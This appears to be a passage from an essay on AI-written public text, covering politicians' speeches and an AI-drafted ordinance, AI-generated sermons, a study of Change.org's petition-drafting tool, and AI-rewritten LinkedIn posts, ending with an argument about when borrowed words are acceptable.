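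A good human speechwriter also does things that a quick request to a chatbot doesn't. She may have worked for the politician for years and know which promises he has broken, and she can tell him that a line is untrue. When a draft passes through several offices, people have to settle what the policy is. A backbencher who generates a speech ten minutes before a debate may deliver sentences that nobody has considered. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made ordinary people's political opinions sound more extreme, and that most of them didn't edit the text. The same shift would matter more in politicians, because they vote on laws.

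The best-documented cases are ones that the politicians publicised themselves. On 20 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read the Commons a speech about the past year in Britain that he had asked ChatGPT to write in the manner of Churchill. Arnold's *Tory MP reads out AI-generated speech in Commons ‘first’* reports that he was calling for a regulator for algorithms. Evans describes himself on his website as the first MP to give a speech in the Commons that AI had written. In May 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read parliament a speech and then revealed that ChatGPT had written part of it. Both speeches were demonstrations that depended on the speaker disclosing ChatGPT's role.

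In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, had ChatGPT help him write an ordinance about replacing water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he did not disclose ChatGPT's role until later. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* approves of this use but argues that he should have disclosed it before the vote. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that generated text has entered an act of the British parliament and that the officials who knew decided not to publicise it.

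Who wrote a law matters even less than who wrote a speech. Professional drafters have long written laws for legislators, and an ordinance about water meters binds a household no matter who wrote it. The public does need someone to have read it closely, and secrecy about the use of a chatbot makes that harder to ensure, because a legislator who knew it had written a clause might read that clause more carefully.

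Citizens use chatbots for political writing too. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a definition broad enough to include complaints to public agencies. People asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. A constituent may send a generated complaint about a pothole and get back a generated reply. Little is lost if someone then repairs the pothole, but if the MP's staff only glance at both letters, the complaint has probably done no good.

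### Sermons

There are few good counts of AI-generated sermons. Surveys of what clergy find acceptable are a weak substitute, because some pastors who aren't comfortable with using AI may do so anyway, and some who approve may never have tried it. In a 2024 survey by Barna, a firm that researches American churches, about one pastor in eight was comfortable with using AI to write sermons, while more than four in ten saw some merit in using it for preparation and research.

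Preachers have openly borrowed sermons for centuries. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of official homilies for its clergy to read aloud, partly because many clergy weren't fit to write their own. In 1711 the essayist Joseph Addison imagined a country squire who gave his chaplain a collection of printed sermons and asked him to preach one each Sunday. Addison recommended the arrangement to other clergymen because he thought they would do better to deliver great sermons well than to labour over poor ones.

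Modern congregations probably expect something more personal, at least from a minister they know. Around the start of 2023, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in the Hamptons, near New York, told his congregation that he was about to deliver a plagiarised sermon and asked them afterwards to guess who had written it. They guessed well-known rabbis and applauded when he named ChatGPT. He replied that he was afraid. That June, more than 300 people attended a service in the Bavarian town of Fürth that was written largely by ChatGPT and delivered by avatars on a screen. Some complained that it had no heart.

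In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome not to prepare their homilies with AI. He warned that the mind, like muscles, weakens without exercise, and said that a homily is a way of sharing faith, which AI cannot do. Critics who worry about losing the work of writing share his first concern, which would apply equally to a priest who reads from a printed collection of homilies.

The second reason is harder to address by editing. A priest can take his explanation of a parable from a commentary, and many do. But when he says what the parable meant to him after his brother died, his listeners take it as testimony. A model can write such a passage for any preacher, whether or not it is true. Much parish preaching falls between these cases, because the priest chooses what to say with particular people in mind, such as a family whose house burned down that week.

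### Petitions that changed without doing better

The strongest evidence on what happens when a program takes over public writing comes from Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 to measure the tool's effect.

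The researchers relied on the fact that writers in the United States, Britain and Canada happened to get full access to the tool eleven weeks before writers in Australia. Petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends until then, so Australia shows roughly what would have happened elsewhere without the tool. If the share of petitions that attract a comment fell by 4 points in the first three countries and by 1.5 in Australia, for example, the researchers would attribute the 2.5-point difference to the tool. They didn't need to know which petitions were generated, though they estimate that over half of those written with access to the tool were.

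The median petition grew from 110 words to 164, and its reading level rose by about a grade and a half. Titles used plain verbs such as "stop" less often and verbs such as "implement" more often. Petitions also became 23% more similar on the researchers' measure. Independent raters thought the newer petitions were better written and more persuasive.

The public didn't respond any better. Only about 39% of petitions reach ten signatures and 35% ever get a comment, so the researchers counted how many reached these thresholds. The share with a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance, and the share with ten signatures didn't improve either. People who wrote their first petition without the tool and their second with it were less successful the second time. But second petitions did worse in every group, including among people who had the tool both times, so the drop is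 weak evidence that the tool hurt.

Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The program may improve the prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing. Readers may suspect AI, although the website hadn't told them about the tool. Or people may feel less attached to a petition they barely wrote, and so do less to share it. The last seems especially plausible, because petitions depend on the people who start them to share them. Nobody has tested it here, but it would mean that generated petitions fail because their senders put less of themselves into them, which is much the same reason critics dislike generated letters.

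The number of people starting petitions didn't rise detectably either. This is evidence against the idea that writing help encourages people who would otherwise stay silent to speak up. But visitors to a petition website have usually decided to act already, and people who stay silent after a friend's bereavement may have other reasons. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could start a petition only through the AI tool.

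### LinkedIn posts

LinkedIn posts appear under a real name and often an employer's, so colleagues can check some of what they claim. Joos and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-rewritten posts about as much as the originals. Asked what they had relied on, 96% of readers mentioned the content and 64% mentioned whether a post sounded like AI. Readers who mentioned sounding like AI rated the rewritten posts slightly lower, but the effect was too small to show up in the overall average.

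Telling the models not to sound like AI made readers more likely to identify the results as AI (45% of the time) than simply asking the models to refine the post (39%). Joos and colleagues distinguish uses that change only the form of a post from those that add content the author never supplied. The second kind matters far more to readers who judge by content. A sales manager loses nothing important if a program tidies her announcement about a new office, but a post about what she learned from losing her biggest client is supposed to report something that happened.

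### Where somebody has to have done the work

One way to sort these practices is by whether the speaker could admit to using a human ghostwriter without embarrassment. A minister could, as could a company director who posts quarterly results, and legislators openly rely on professional drafters. In these cases listeners want to know what the speaker is committed to, so a program can do part of the writing, as a staff member would, provided that someone responsible has read the result and means it.

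A pupil or an applicant could not make that admission, because the reader is using the text to judge the person who wrote it. A teacher can't judge a pupil by someone else's essay, however good and accurate it is. The pupil loses the most, because writing the essay was also meant to teach them something. An applicant for a master's degree can usually write already, so a university that mainly wants to know about motives could reasonably allow help with the English and ask about the rest in an interview.

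Sermons and petitions can use borrowed words, but both still depend on someone's personal effort. A congregation can accept a borrowed explanation and still need its own priest to have thought about the people he is addressing. People who sign a petition for a pedestrian crossing care about the crossing rather than the prose, but the campaign still needs an organiser who will knock on doors.

Politicians also move between the two kinds of speech. A minister can read a department's statement on water meters in the afternoon and then pay tribute to a colleague who has died. Nobody in the chamber would care who drafted the statement. The colleague's family, listening from the gallery, would hear the tribute much as mourners hear a eulogy, and would want its stories to come from the minister's own memory.
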